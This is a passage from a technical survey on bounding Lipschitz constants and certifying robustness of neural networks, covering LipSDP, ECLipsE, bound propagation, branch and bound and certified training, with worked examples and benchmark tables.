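The sampled value is often much closer to the true constant, but certifying with it is unsafe because a value that is 42% too low would make every certified radius about 1.7 times too large. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, accept lower bounds as a general indication of robustness but not as a basis for certificates. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) likewise describes the robustness it achieves as empirical, because its training method penalises a network for exceeding a target constant at sampled pairs of inputs and nothing guarantees the target between samples.

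### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the exact l2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two linear layers. In the networks they used for the proof, the second layer adds up the hidden neurons. The gradient at any input is then the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any choice of neurons can produce. Whether adding a vector makes the sum longer depends on which others are already in it, so one cannot decide neuron by neuron. With 100 neurons there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, or about 10³⁰. An efficient method for always finding the longest sum could be used to solve every problem in the class NP efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

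The theorem covers only exact computation in the worst case, so a particular trained network may still be easy to analyse, and an efficient method might still always come close to the exact answer. Later results rule out much of the second possibility. Jordan and Dimakis showed that for the l1 and l-infinity constants, any efficient approximation method must be wrong on some networks by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the hardness of exact computation to all the usual norms and reports that with three layers, approximation within any constant factor is NP-hard.

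Having few inputs helps only if the network is also shallow. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each, so one can list the regions and compute the Jacobian once per region. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, there are on the order of 10,000 regions for two inputs, but the general limit on their number rises to the order of 10²⁰ for ten inputs. Froese and colleagues show that, under the same hypothesis, no method can do fundamentally better than this listing in general. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within a factor of 22/21 for deep networks, even those with one input and one output.

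Restricting the type of network sometimes makes the problem easier, depending on the norm. For input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input, Froese and colleagues give an efficient method for computing the l1 constant. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that the l2 constant is still NP-hard to compute, even with a single hidden layer.

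Exact constants can still be computed for small networks, and good upper bounds for particular larger ones. Jordan and Dimakis computed their exact constants for the digit networks in about 69 seconds on average, using a solver that takes exponential time in the worst case. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound, though they doubt that the method will scale to leading image classifiers. Tight bounds are easier to obtain over small regions. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) obtained certified local bounds that approached the norm of the Jacobian at the region's centre as the region shrank.

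## Bounding several layers at once

The product bound keeps one number per layer, the maximum length of the perturbation after that layer. In the earlier example of diag(2, 0.5) followed by diag(0.5, 2), the first matrix maps the perturbations of length 1 to an ellipse with semi-axes 2 and 0.5. The product bound replaces this ellipse with a circle of radius 2, so it doesn't account for the second matrix undoing the first. Methods that bound several layers together keep this information about direction.

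The best known of them is LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced for the l2 norm in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). SDP stands for semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which some matrix M must satisfy xᵀMx ≤ 0 (or ≥ 0) for every vector x. Standard solvers find the global optimum of such problems.

### From slopes to a matrix inequality

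LipSDP starts from the slope of the activation function. For any two numbers u and v, a line through the corresponding points on the graph of the activation φ has a slope between two fixed limits:

α ≤ (φ(u) − φ(v)) / (u − v) ≤ β.

For ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, limits of 0 and 1 are valid.

Now run the network on two inputs and compare what happens at one neuron. Let p be the difference between the two numbers that enter the activation, and q the difference between the two that come out. With limits of 0 and 1, q lies somewhere between 0 and p, and therefore

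q(p − q) ≥ 0.

If a ReLU neuron's input goes from −1 to 2, the input changes by p = 3 and the output by q = 2, so the left side is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. This quadratic constraint is stronger than the fact that ReLU never enlarges a distance, because it rules out q = −p, which that fact alone would permit.

There is one such constraint per neuron. Give neuron j a weight t_j that is zero or positive, and let d be the change in the network's input and e the change in its output. LipSDP looks for weights and a number L such that

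‖e‖² + 2 · Σ t_j q_j (p_j − q_j) ≤ L² ‖d‖²

for all values of d and of the q's. The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so removing it can only make the left side smaller. What remains is ‖e‖² ≤ L²‖d‖², which says that L is a Lipschitz bound. The inequality has to hold even for combinations of d and q that no pair of inputs produces. This makes the problem tractable, but it is also why the bound can exceed the true constant.

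Each p is a weighted sum of changes in the layer before, and the biases cancel. Both sides are therefore quadratic expressions in d and the q's, and we can collect their coefficients in a matrix. For one hidden layer with weight matrices W₀ and W₁, the matrix is

M = [ −L²I, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ],

where the semicolon starts a new row, I is the identity matrix and T has the weights t_j on its diagonal. The inequality above holds if and only if vᵀMv ≤ 0 for every vector v. Because M is linear in L² and in the weights, a solver can search for both together and return the smallest L² that works.

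### The absolute-value network by hand

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, and its product bound is 2. Let the input change by d and the two neurons' outputs by a and b. The numbers entering the neurons change by d and −d, so the constraints are a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0. The output changes by a + b. With both weights equal to t, the inequality to prove is

(a + b)² + 2t · a(d − a) + 2t · b(−d − b) ≤ L²d².

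Writing s for a + b and r for a − b, and moving everything to the right-hand side, turns this into

0 ≤ (L² − t)d² + t(d − r)² + (t − 1)s².

If t is at least 1 and L² is at least t, no term is negative and the inequality holds. Both conditions are necessary because setting d and r to zero leaves only the last term, and setting r = d and s = 0 leaves only the first. The smallest possible L² is therefore 1, at t = 1, so the method proves L = 1, which is the true constant.

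LipSDP gives a tighter bound because it uses the lower limit on the activation's slope. If we replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which also never increases distances, the network would compute |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, and the bound of 2 would be exact. The product bound has to cover this case, but LipSDP excludes it because |x| has negative slopes.

The choice t = 2 and L² = 4 also satisfies the inequality and gives the product bound. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, show that for a network of any depth, a simple formula based on the layers' spectral norms gives weights that prove exactly the product bound. The bound from the best weights is therefore never worse than the product bound.

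Bounding several layers at once doesn't always beat multiplying their separate bounds. In the earlier variant that subtracts the two neurons and so computes x, the output change is r, and the inequality requires L² ≥ t²/(t − 1). The right side has its minimum of 4 at t = 2, so LipSDP returns 2, the same as the product and twice the true constant. Unequal weights don't help, because the network is symmetric. The bound is loose because the slope limits still allow both neurons to be on at once. LipSDP gets |x| right only because the two slopes would cancel in that case.

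The norm of the product of all the weight matrices, ‖W_ℓ ⋯ W₁W₀‖, is a lower limit on what LipSDP can return, because the identity function also has slopes between 0 and 1 and the bound must cover a network with that activation. The norm can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, as in the subtraction example, where it is 2 and the true constant is 1. Fazlyab and colleagues, however, describe it as a naive lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. They found that LipSDP's bounds nearly matched it on networks trained on MNIST, and concluded that the true constants were close too. The match does show that no method using only the slope limits of 0 and 1 could have given much tighter bounds on those networks, but it doesn't show how close the bounds were to the true constants.

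### The unsound variant

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight for all the neurons in a layer, and LipSDP-Neuron uses one weight per neuron. LipSDP-Network adds a weight for every pair of neurons, which was meant to give the tightest bounds. The extra constraint for neurons 1 and 2 is

(q₁ − q₂) · ((p₁ − p₂) − (q₁ − q₂)) ≥ 0.

In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed that this constraint can be false. If one ReLU neuron's input goes from −1.5 to 0 and another's goes from 0 to 1, then p₁ = 1.5, q₁ = 0, p₂ = 1 and q₂ = 1, and the left side is −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. The slope limits apply to two points on the activation's graph, but the pair constraint compares the changes in two neurons, which involves four points, and the same limits need not hold there.

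Pauli and colleagues built a two-neuron tanh network that closely approximates a cosine between −π/2 and π/2, so its slope reaches nearly 1. Both neurons have the same input weight, so these weights cancel in the pair constraint and the input disappears from the inequality. LipSDP-Network then wrongly certifies every positive value of L, however small, as a Lipschitz bound.

LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain sound because they use only the constraints for individual neurons. An implementation can be checked by confirming that T is a diagonal matrix. Luo and colleagues define LipSDP in their 2026 review with the set of weights from the original lemma, so anyone implementing that definition should leave out the pair terms. The same error affects Chordal-LipSDP, a later method for speeding up the calculation. Xu and Sivaranjani note in *ECLipsE* that Chordal-LipSDP gives valid bounds only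 in its setting without coupling between neurons.

### Cost and splitting

The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every hidden neuron. For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that the computation time of LipSDP-Neuron grows as n⁴m⁴, so doubling either the depth or the width makes the calculation take about 16 times as long. The calculation is slow even for a single hidden layer if that layer is wide. In Fazlyab and colleagues' tests, it took 5 seconds for a layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. LipSDP-Layer has far fewer weights to choose but the same large matrix, and it took 473 seconds for 3,000 neurons.

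The easiest remedy is to cut the network into pieces, run LipSDP on each, in parallel if desired, and multiply the resulting bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues cut a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons into five-layer pieces and obtained a bound in about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer.

The method tracks direction within each piece but passes only a single number from one piece to the next. Each cut therefore reintroduces the looseness of the product bound at that point. In the |x| network, cutting between the two layers gives √2 × √2 = 2 again.

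### Passing an ellipsoid forward

ECLipsE avoids both the large matrix and the cuts. Each layer's constraints involve only that layer and the one before it, so most of the LipSDP matrix is zero. Xu and Sivaranjani use this to replace the large inequality with a sequence of small ones, one per layer. The method starts with M₀ = I and computes

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ · Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i,

where W_i is the layer's weight matrix and Λ_i is a diagonal matrix holding the weights on its constraints, in a different scaling from T. The large inequality holds exactly when every M_i has only positive eigenvalues and the last one passes a final test that involves L. The best L for the chosen weights is the square root of the spectral norm of W_l M_{l−1}⁻¹ W_lᵀ, where W_l is the output layer's weight matrix.

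For any two inputs that differ by d, the change z in the output of layer i satisfies zᵀM_i z ≤ ‖d‖². The matrix M_i therefore defines an ellipsoid that contains all possible values of z. The product bound also has this form, but its ellipsoid is always a ball.

For the |x| network with both weights equal to λ, the ellipse after the hidden layer is

λ · s²/2 + (λ − λ²/2) · r²/2 ≤ d²,

where λ must be below 2. The output layer adds the two neurons, so only s matters, and the resulting Lipschitz bound is √(2/λ). A larger λ makes the ellipse narrower in the direction of s and, above 1, longer in the direction of r, which the output layer ignores. As λ approaches 2, the bound approaches the true constant of 1.

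The two versions of the algorithm differ in how they choose the weights. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program at each layer to find the weights that minimise the maximum stretch after the next weight matrix. Its bound on the |x| network therefore gets arbitrarily close to 1. ECLipsE-Fast ignores the next matrix and uses one weight per layer, 2 divided by the spectral norm of W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ, so it needs no solver. On the same network it gives λ = 1 and a bound of √2, about 1.41, which lies between the true constant and the product bound.

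Replacing the large inequality with small ones doesn't loosen the bound as long as the weights are the same. Choosing the weights one layer at a time can loosen it, since the best choice for the next layer may not be best for the whole network. However, this makes the amount of computation grow only in proportion to depth. Xu and Sivaranjani estimate it as nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast.

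Syed and Hu pass the same kind of matrix from layer to layer but try several other formulas for the weights. The simplest multiplies ECLipsE-Fast's weight by a number c between 0 and 2. On the |x| network this gives a bound of √(2/c), so c just below 2 is best. On the subtraction network c = 1 is best, so the best value depends on the layers that follow. Another formula sums the absolute values in each row of W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ instead of computing the matrix's spectral norm. This gives every neuron its own weight and takes less time. Since each formula gives a valid bound, one can compute them all and keep the lowest.

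The formula that gave the tightest bound varied by network. On four small networks trained on MNIST, the best formula lowered ECLipsE-Fast's bound by 3% to 8%, in one case from 18.79 to 17.32. The row-sum formula gave looser bounds than ECLipsE-Fast on three of these four networks, but it was the best on random networks with 100 layers of 100 neurons, where it lowered the bound from 74.57 to 67.64. Setting c to 1.3 tightened the bounds on the MNIST networks but loosened them on the random ones.

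### Convolutions and backward recursion

These algorithms treat every layer as a full matrix, which is wasteful for convolutional layers because they apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights, but the full matrix for applying it to a 32 by 32 image has about a million entries.

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, avoid this by treating the layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system. They use dynamic programming, which solves a multi-step problem by working backwards from the last step. They start with the squared length of the change at the network's output. Working back through the layers, they look for a function of the change at each layer's input that is at least as large as the corresponding function of the change at its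 output. At the network's input, this function must be at most L²‖d‖².

The best possible functions are too complicated to compute, so Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer allow only quadratic ones, zᵀXz. The matrix X then passes from layer to layer, and each layer contributes a separate small condition. In ECLipsE, an ellipsoid summarises what the earlier layers can produce, whereas X bounds how strongly the later layers will amplify a change in each direction. For convolutions, Pauli et al. use a description from control theory that keeps the filter small and uses the fact that it is the same at every position. The method also covers pooling and residual layers, and they applied it to networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

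Another way to save memory is to keep the whole problem but change the solver. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum. Gradient-based methods can then search for that optimum with much less memory than ordinary semidefinite solvers need, but they may not reach it. LipDiff, a 2024 method that also optimises eigenvalues, did badly in Xu and Sivaranjani's tests. On a random network with 50 layers of 40 neurons, its bound was 2.6 million times the product bound.

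### Optimising over slopes directly

LiPopt and SeqLip treat the neurons' slopes, s₁ and s₂, as unknowns between 0 and 1. In the |x| network, the output's slope is s₁ − s₂, which has a largest absolute value of 1. In the subtraction network, it is s₁ + s₂, which has a maximum of 2. These bounds match LipSDP's because the slopes can again vary independently.

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher developed LiPopt for general networks, where the gradient is a polynomial in the slopes. Each path through the network contributes a term that is the product of its weights and slopes, so the degree rises with depth. Finding the exact maximum is hard, so LiPopt solves easier problems whose optimum is at least as high as the true maximum, which gives a valid upper bound. It uses the network's sparsity, meaning that each neuron connects directly only to neighbouring layers and sometimes only to a few neurons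 there. Xu and Sivaranjani list LiPopt among the methods for the l-infinity norm, which LipSDP covers only through a conversion from l2.

SeqLip, by Virmaux and Scaman, splits the problem at the activation layers. It factors each weight matrix into directions and stretch factors. For each activation layer, it then searches for the pattern of on and off neurons that best aligns the strongest directions on the two sides, and it multiplies the results for all the layers. An exact search has to consider 2^m patterns for m neurons, or about a trillion for 40, so Virmaux and Scaman use a greedy search. As Fazlyab and colleagues point out, the greedy search may return a value below the true constant, and such a value cannot support a certificate.

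### Measured tightness and run time

In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani compared the LipSDP-type methods on a laptop, using random ReLU networks with four inputs, one output and 80 neurons per layer. Each cell below gives the bound as a fraction of the product bound, followed by the run time.

| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.878 (125 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) |
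| 30 | over 15 min | 0.738 (43 s) | 0.861 (393 s) | 0.864 (0.06 s) |
| 50 | over 15 min | 0.670 (82 s) | over 15 min | 0.823 (0.09 s) |
| 100 | not reached | 0.557 (157 s) | not reached | 0.751 (0.14 s) |

Choosing the weights layer by layer barely loosens the bound here. ECLipsE matches LipSDP-Neuron to three decimal places at 20 layers, and ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound within half a percent of LipSDP-Layer's while running thousands of times faster.

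However, all four methods give bounds fairly close to the product. A fraction of 0.557 after 100 layers is an average reduction of about 0.6% per layer. On Virmaux and Scaman's trained ten-layer networks, the product overstated the estimated constant by at least a factor of 2 per layer. Those networks differ from the random ones, whose true constants nobody measured, but such small reductions would not close a gap that large.

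The advantage also shrinks as networks get wider. With 50 layers, ECLipsE-Fast's bound was 0.868 of the product at 150 neurons per layer, 0.904 at 500 and 0.912 at 1,000. At 150 neurons, ECLipsE's bound was 0.744 of the product and took 388 seconds, while LipSDP-Neuron with splitting gave 0.758 in 451 seconds. At 300 neurons, neither finished within 30 minutes.

The evidence on CPLip, an older method, is inconsistent. Fazlyab and colleagues found it looser than LipSDP-Neuron on MNIST networks. In Xu and Sivaranjani's 2024 tests it was much tighter than LipSDP-Neuron (0.42 of the product against 0.71 on 20 layers of 40 neurons), but in their 2025 tests it was one of the loosest methods. CPLip is of little use for deep networks in any case, because its run time rises steeply with depth. It took under a second on a ten-layer network and more than ten minutes on the 20-layer one.

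### Local versions

So far the slope limits have been 0 and 1 for every neuron. If inputs come only from a small region, many neurons have much narrower limits. Xu and Sivaranjani use these narrower limits in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, their 2025 successor to ECLipsE.

The method takes a ball of inputs and runs the network once on the centre. At each layer, it uses the ellipsoid from the previous layer to bound how fast each neuron's input can change. Multiplying this bound by the ball's radius gives a range for the neuron's input around its value at the centre. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 at the centre and has a bound of 4. For a ball of radius 0.5, its input ranges from 1 to 5, so the neuron is on throughout the ball and its slope is exactly 1. For a radius of 1, the range is from −1 to 7, and the slope limits return to 0 and 1.

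The algorithm uses the narrower limits to compute the next ellipsoid, so it passes both the ellipsoid's matrix and the network's values at the centre from layer to layer. Because those values depend on the biases, the local method can distinguish networks that global LipSDP treats as identical. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is linear on the whole ball, and the algorithm multiplies the layer's matrix into the next one before taking any norm.

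How much a local bound improves on the global one depends heavily on the size of the ball. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons and leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU with a small positive slope for negative inputs. The product bound was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the norm of the Jacobian at the centre was 0.0015. As they reduced the radius from 5 to 1/3125, the local bounds fell by many orders of magnitude and approached 0.0015. The most accurate version dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and a version that needs less computation did so at 1/125. On large balls the local bound is close to the global one, so Xu and Sivaranjani recommend the global method there because it needs less computation.

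A certificate based on a local bound cannot extend beyond the ball where the bound holds. With a margin of 2 and a local bound of 5 on a ball of radius 0.1, the formula M / (√2 · L) gives a radius of 0.283, but the certificate extends only to 0.1. A larger ball allows a larger certificate but usually raises L, so one has to try several sizes. Xu and Sivaranjani did this for an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, which they had trained to have small gradients. The average certified radius was 6.14 times the one from the global product bound of 236. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from treating layers together and how much from restricting the inputs.

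On larger random networks, with 30 to 70 layers, the local bounds were usually close to those from ECLipsE and from LipSDP-Neuron with splitting, except when the network was almost flat across the chosen ball. On one network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, the most accurate local bound was more than ten million times lower than the bound from LipSDP-Neuron with splitting. A gain like this depends on where the ball is, so it should not be treated as typical.

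### The largest networks so far

The network with the most weights in these tests had nearly 50 million, in 50 layers of 1,000 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast bounded its Lipschitz constant in 15.6 seconds, though the bound was only 9% below the product. The full ECLipsE algorithm, which gives tighter bounds, handled up to 200 neurons per layer at that depth and took 23 minutes. The local versions handled up to 70 layers and 120 neurons per layer within an hour.

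TinyLlama, the small language model from the earlier error test, has about 22 times as many weights as the largest of these networks. Its self-attention is an obstacle as well as its size, because LipSDP and its successors rely on fixed slope limits for each activation, whereas self-attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input.

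## Following a set of inputs through the layers

We can certify a decision without a Lipschitz constant by following the set of all permitted inputs through the network. We first compute an enclosure, which is a set that contains every value the first layer can output for those inputs. We then pass this enclosure to the next layer and repeat the process until we reach the scores. If the same class has the highest score throughout the final enclosure, no permitted perturbation can change the decision. An enclosure may also contain values that the layer cannot produce, and these extra values make the method loose.

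### Intervals

The simplest enclosure is a box, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number. An l-infinity ball is already a box. If a box has centre c and half-widths r, a linear layer turns them into

new centre = Wc + b, new half-widths = |W| r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so we can apply it to the two limits separately. This is interval propagation, and it takes only about twice as much computation as running the network normally. At the output, it helps to bound the difference between two classes' scores directly, because some of the last layer's weights may then cancel.

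Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its hidden neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its output is h₁ + h₂. Both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 2, and adding these ranges gives an interval from 0 to 4 for the network's output. The true maximum is 2. An output of 4 would require both neurons to reach 2 at once, but h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

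This kind of error can grow with depth. Rotating a square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the original square. After 20 such rotations, each followed by a new box, the enclosure is (√2)²⁰ = 1,024 times too wide. A rotation preserves Euclidean distances, so the l2 product bound stays at 1. The l-infinity product bound also grows to 1,024, because the absolute values in each row of the rotation matrix sum to √2. Interval propagation is never looser than the l-infinity product bound, since a layer can multiply the largest half-width by at most the largest absolute row sum of its weight matrix.

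Intervals have the advantage when neurons stay on or off throughout the region. Take y = x + 100 · ReLU(x − 1), with x within 0.1 of zero. The ReLU's input is between −1.1 and −0.9, so it outputs zero, and the interval for y is exactly −0.1 to 0.1. The global Lipschitz constant is 101, the slope for x above 1, and it only guarantees that y changes by at most 10.1. No global Lipschitz bound can improve on this, because 101 is the exact constant. Intervals can therefore be far better or far worse than a global l2 bound, depending on the network and the region.

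Some verifiers use shapes that can rotate with the set of inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes two, CORA and PyRAT, that use zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all sums formed by taking one point from each of several line segments, which may point in any direction. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly onto another zonotope, so 20 rotations don't enlarge it, but the ReLUs still require an approximation.

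### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, bound each neuron with linear functions instead of fixed limits. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is positive, the ReLU outputs z, and if u is negative, it outputs zero, so neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and its output h lies between two lines:

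a · z ≤ h ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Any slope a from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, and CROWN normally chooses 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for better slopes by gradient ascent. The search can stop at any time because every slope it tries gives a sound bound.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain how to combine these lines in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. To find an upper bound on an output, we start with its formula in terms of the last hidden layer. We replace each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative. We then write each z in terms of the layer before and repeat until only the network's inputs remain. The result has the form A·x + c, and its maximum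 over an l-infinity ball of radius ε around x₀ is A·x₀ + c plus ε times the sum of the absolute values in A.

In the two-neuron example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1 for both neurons. Adding the two lines gives

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2,

which is at most 3. The bound falls from 4 to 3 because x₂ cancels. If we had stopped at the hidden layer and put in the largest value of each z, each line would have given 2 and the total would again have been 4. This is why the method traces bounds all the way back to the input. For the 20 rotations, tracing back multiplies the matrices together. They amount to a half-turn, so the enclosure is exact.

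This method takes more computation because the lines for a neuron depend on its l and u, which need their own backward pass, so it has to work through the network again for each hidden layer. But it works for any operation that we can enclose between linear functions. Kaulen and colleagues list transformers, sine functions and max pooling among those supported by the library behind α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. The method can therefore handle the products inside self-attention, which LipSDP's fixed slope limits cannot describe.

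### Why better lines are not enough

No choice of lines can lower the bound of 3 to the true maximum of 2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons receive 1 and output 1. The smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between −2 and 2 is the triangle with corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). This triangle includes the point (1, 1.5), so it allows each neuron to output 1.5, for a network total of 3. Any method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex set has to allow this total, however well it solves the resulting optimisation problem.

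Salman, Yang and colleagues named this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They solved such relaxations to optimality on trained networks and found that a wide gap usually remained between the resulting bounds and the best attacks. Enclosing several neurons jointly can give tighter bounds than this limit allows. In the example, the smallest convex set around all the pairs (h₁, h₂) that the network can produce gives exactly 2. Finding such a set for a whole layer takes a lot of computation, so α,β-CROWN instead adds selected linear constraints, called cutting planes, that can involve several neurons.

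### Branch and bound

Suppose the example network is safe as long as its output stays below 2.5. The bound of 3 neither proves this nor refutes it. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases in which an unstable neuron is definitely on or definitely off, and then bounds each case separately:

- If the first neuron is off, the output is h₂, which is at most 2.
- If the first neuron is on, the bound is still 3, so we split on the second neuron as well.
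- If both are on, the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only the first is on, the output is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

Every final case has a bound of 2, so the network is safe. With enough time, splitting on neurons decides any such question about a ReLU network, because the network is linear once every neuron is fixed. But each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. In practice, most cases end early because a few splits tighten the bound enough. PyRAT splits the input region for small problems and splits on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

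The choice of which neuron to split matters a great deal. Shi and colleagues estimate how much looseness each unstable neuron contributes, weight it by the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass, and split the neuron with the highest score. Ruling out parts of a case early also helps. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Clip-and-Verify cut α,β-CROWN's running time by more than half when proving that neural controllers are stable. These improvements make more problems solvable within a time limit, but the worst-case running time remains exponential.

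### Local Lipschitz bounds from the Jacobian

Enclosures can also give a Lipschitz bound for a region by bounding the norm of the Jacobian there. Luo and colleagues explain that this works on a convex region, such as a ball or a box, because the straight line between any two inputs in the region stays inside it.

Bound propagation shows that, over a small region, some diagonal entries of D₁ and D₂ in the Jacobian W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ are always 1 and others are always 0. The remaining entries, which belong to unstable neurons, can be anything from 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues work backward from the last weight matrix to the input to bound the Jacobian's largest possible l-infinity norm.

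The difficult step is multiplying an uncertain number, J, by an uncertain slope between 0 and 1. If J lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so does the product, and an earlier method called RecurJac keeps only these two limits. Shi and colleagues bound the product between the lines 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, which are 1.5 apart rather than 3. They prove that no other pair of lines is tighter, and show that RecurJac is a special case of their method with looser bounds.

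The comparison covers networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives l-infinity bounds, computed without branching and averaged over regions around 100 test images.

| Data and network | Product bound | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Product ÷ Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 4.7 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 15 |
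| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 348 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 332 |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 3,473 |

The last column overstates how much locality alone contributes, because the product bound is not only global but also treats the layers separately. The true global constants of these networks are unknown, so the two effects can't be separated. The improved bounds are also still large. With a bound of 25,096 and a margin of 10, the l-infinity formula M / (2L) gives a radius of about 0.0002, roughly a twentieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

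On a network small enough for an exact solver, Shi and colleagues obtained a bound of 12.28 without branching. The true local constant was 12.13, and the product bound was 24.31. On a wider version, their method gave a bound of 35.7 in about 7 seconds, and a minute of branching lowered it to 28.7. The product bound for that network was 49, and the exact solver had only reached an upper bound of 457 after 1,000 seconds. Branching also reduced the bound for the fully connected MNIST network from 688 to 397. For the convolutional MNIST network, a minute of branching lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459.

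A stage in a pipeline can use such a bound as its gain only if all its inputs lie inside the region.

The signs of the Jacobian's entries can also show whether an output always rises with an input. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person has a high income, then varied one feature at a time over its whole range. For 98 of 100 people, they proved that the predicted confidence in a high income always rises with weekly working hours, compared with 95 using RecurJac. For age, they proved the same for 40 people, compared with 32 using RecurJac.

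### Looser enclosures can train better networks

Certified training uses enclosures to train the network. At each step, it computes the worst scores that the enclosure permits and adjusts the weights to improve them. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022) that training with intervals often leads to higher certified accuracy than training with linear relaxations, even though the relaxations are tighter.

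They attribute this to the shape of the training objective. With tighter relaxations, small changes in the weights can make the objective jump or change erratically, which makes it hard to optimise by following gradients. For example, CROWN's lower line switches abruptly from h ≥ 0 to h ≥ z as u grows past −l, whereas interval limits have no such switch.

Researchers therefore often train with a loose method and verify with a tight one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes six image classifiers from Kaulen that reach state-of-the-art certified accuracy. Kaulen trained them with MTL-IBP, which combines an interval-based objective with ordinary adversarial examples, then checked 10,000 test images per network with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds for each.

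| Data and l-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

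At radius 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but it may be more robust. If every undecided image turned out to be safe, its score would rise to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The current ranking results from the verifier's time limit, which left these images undecided.

### What current verifiers can certify

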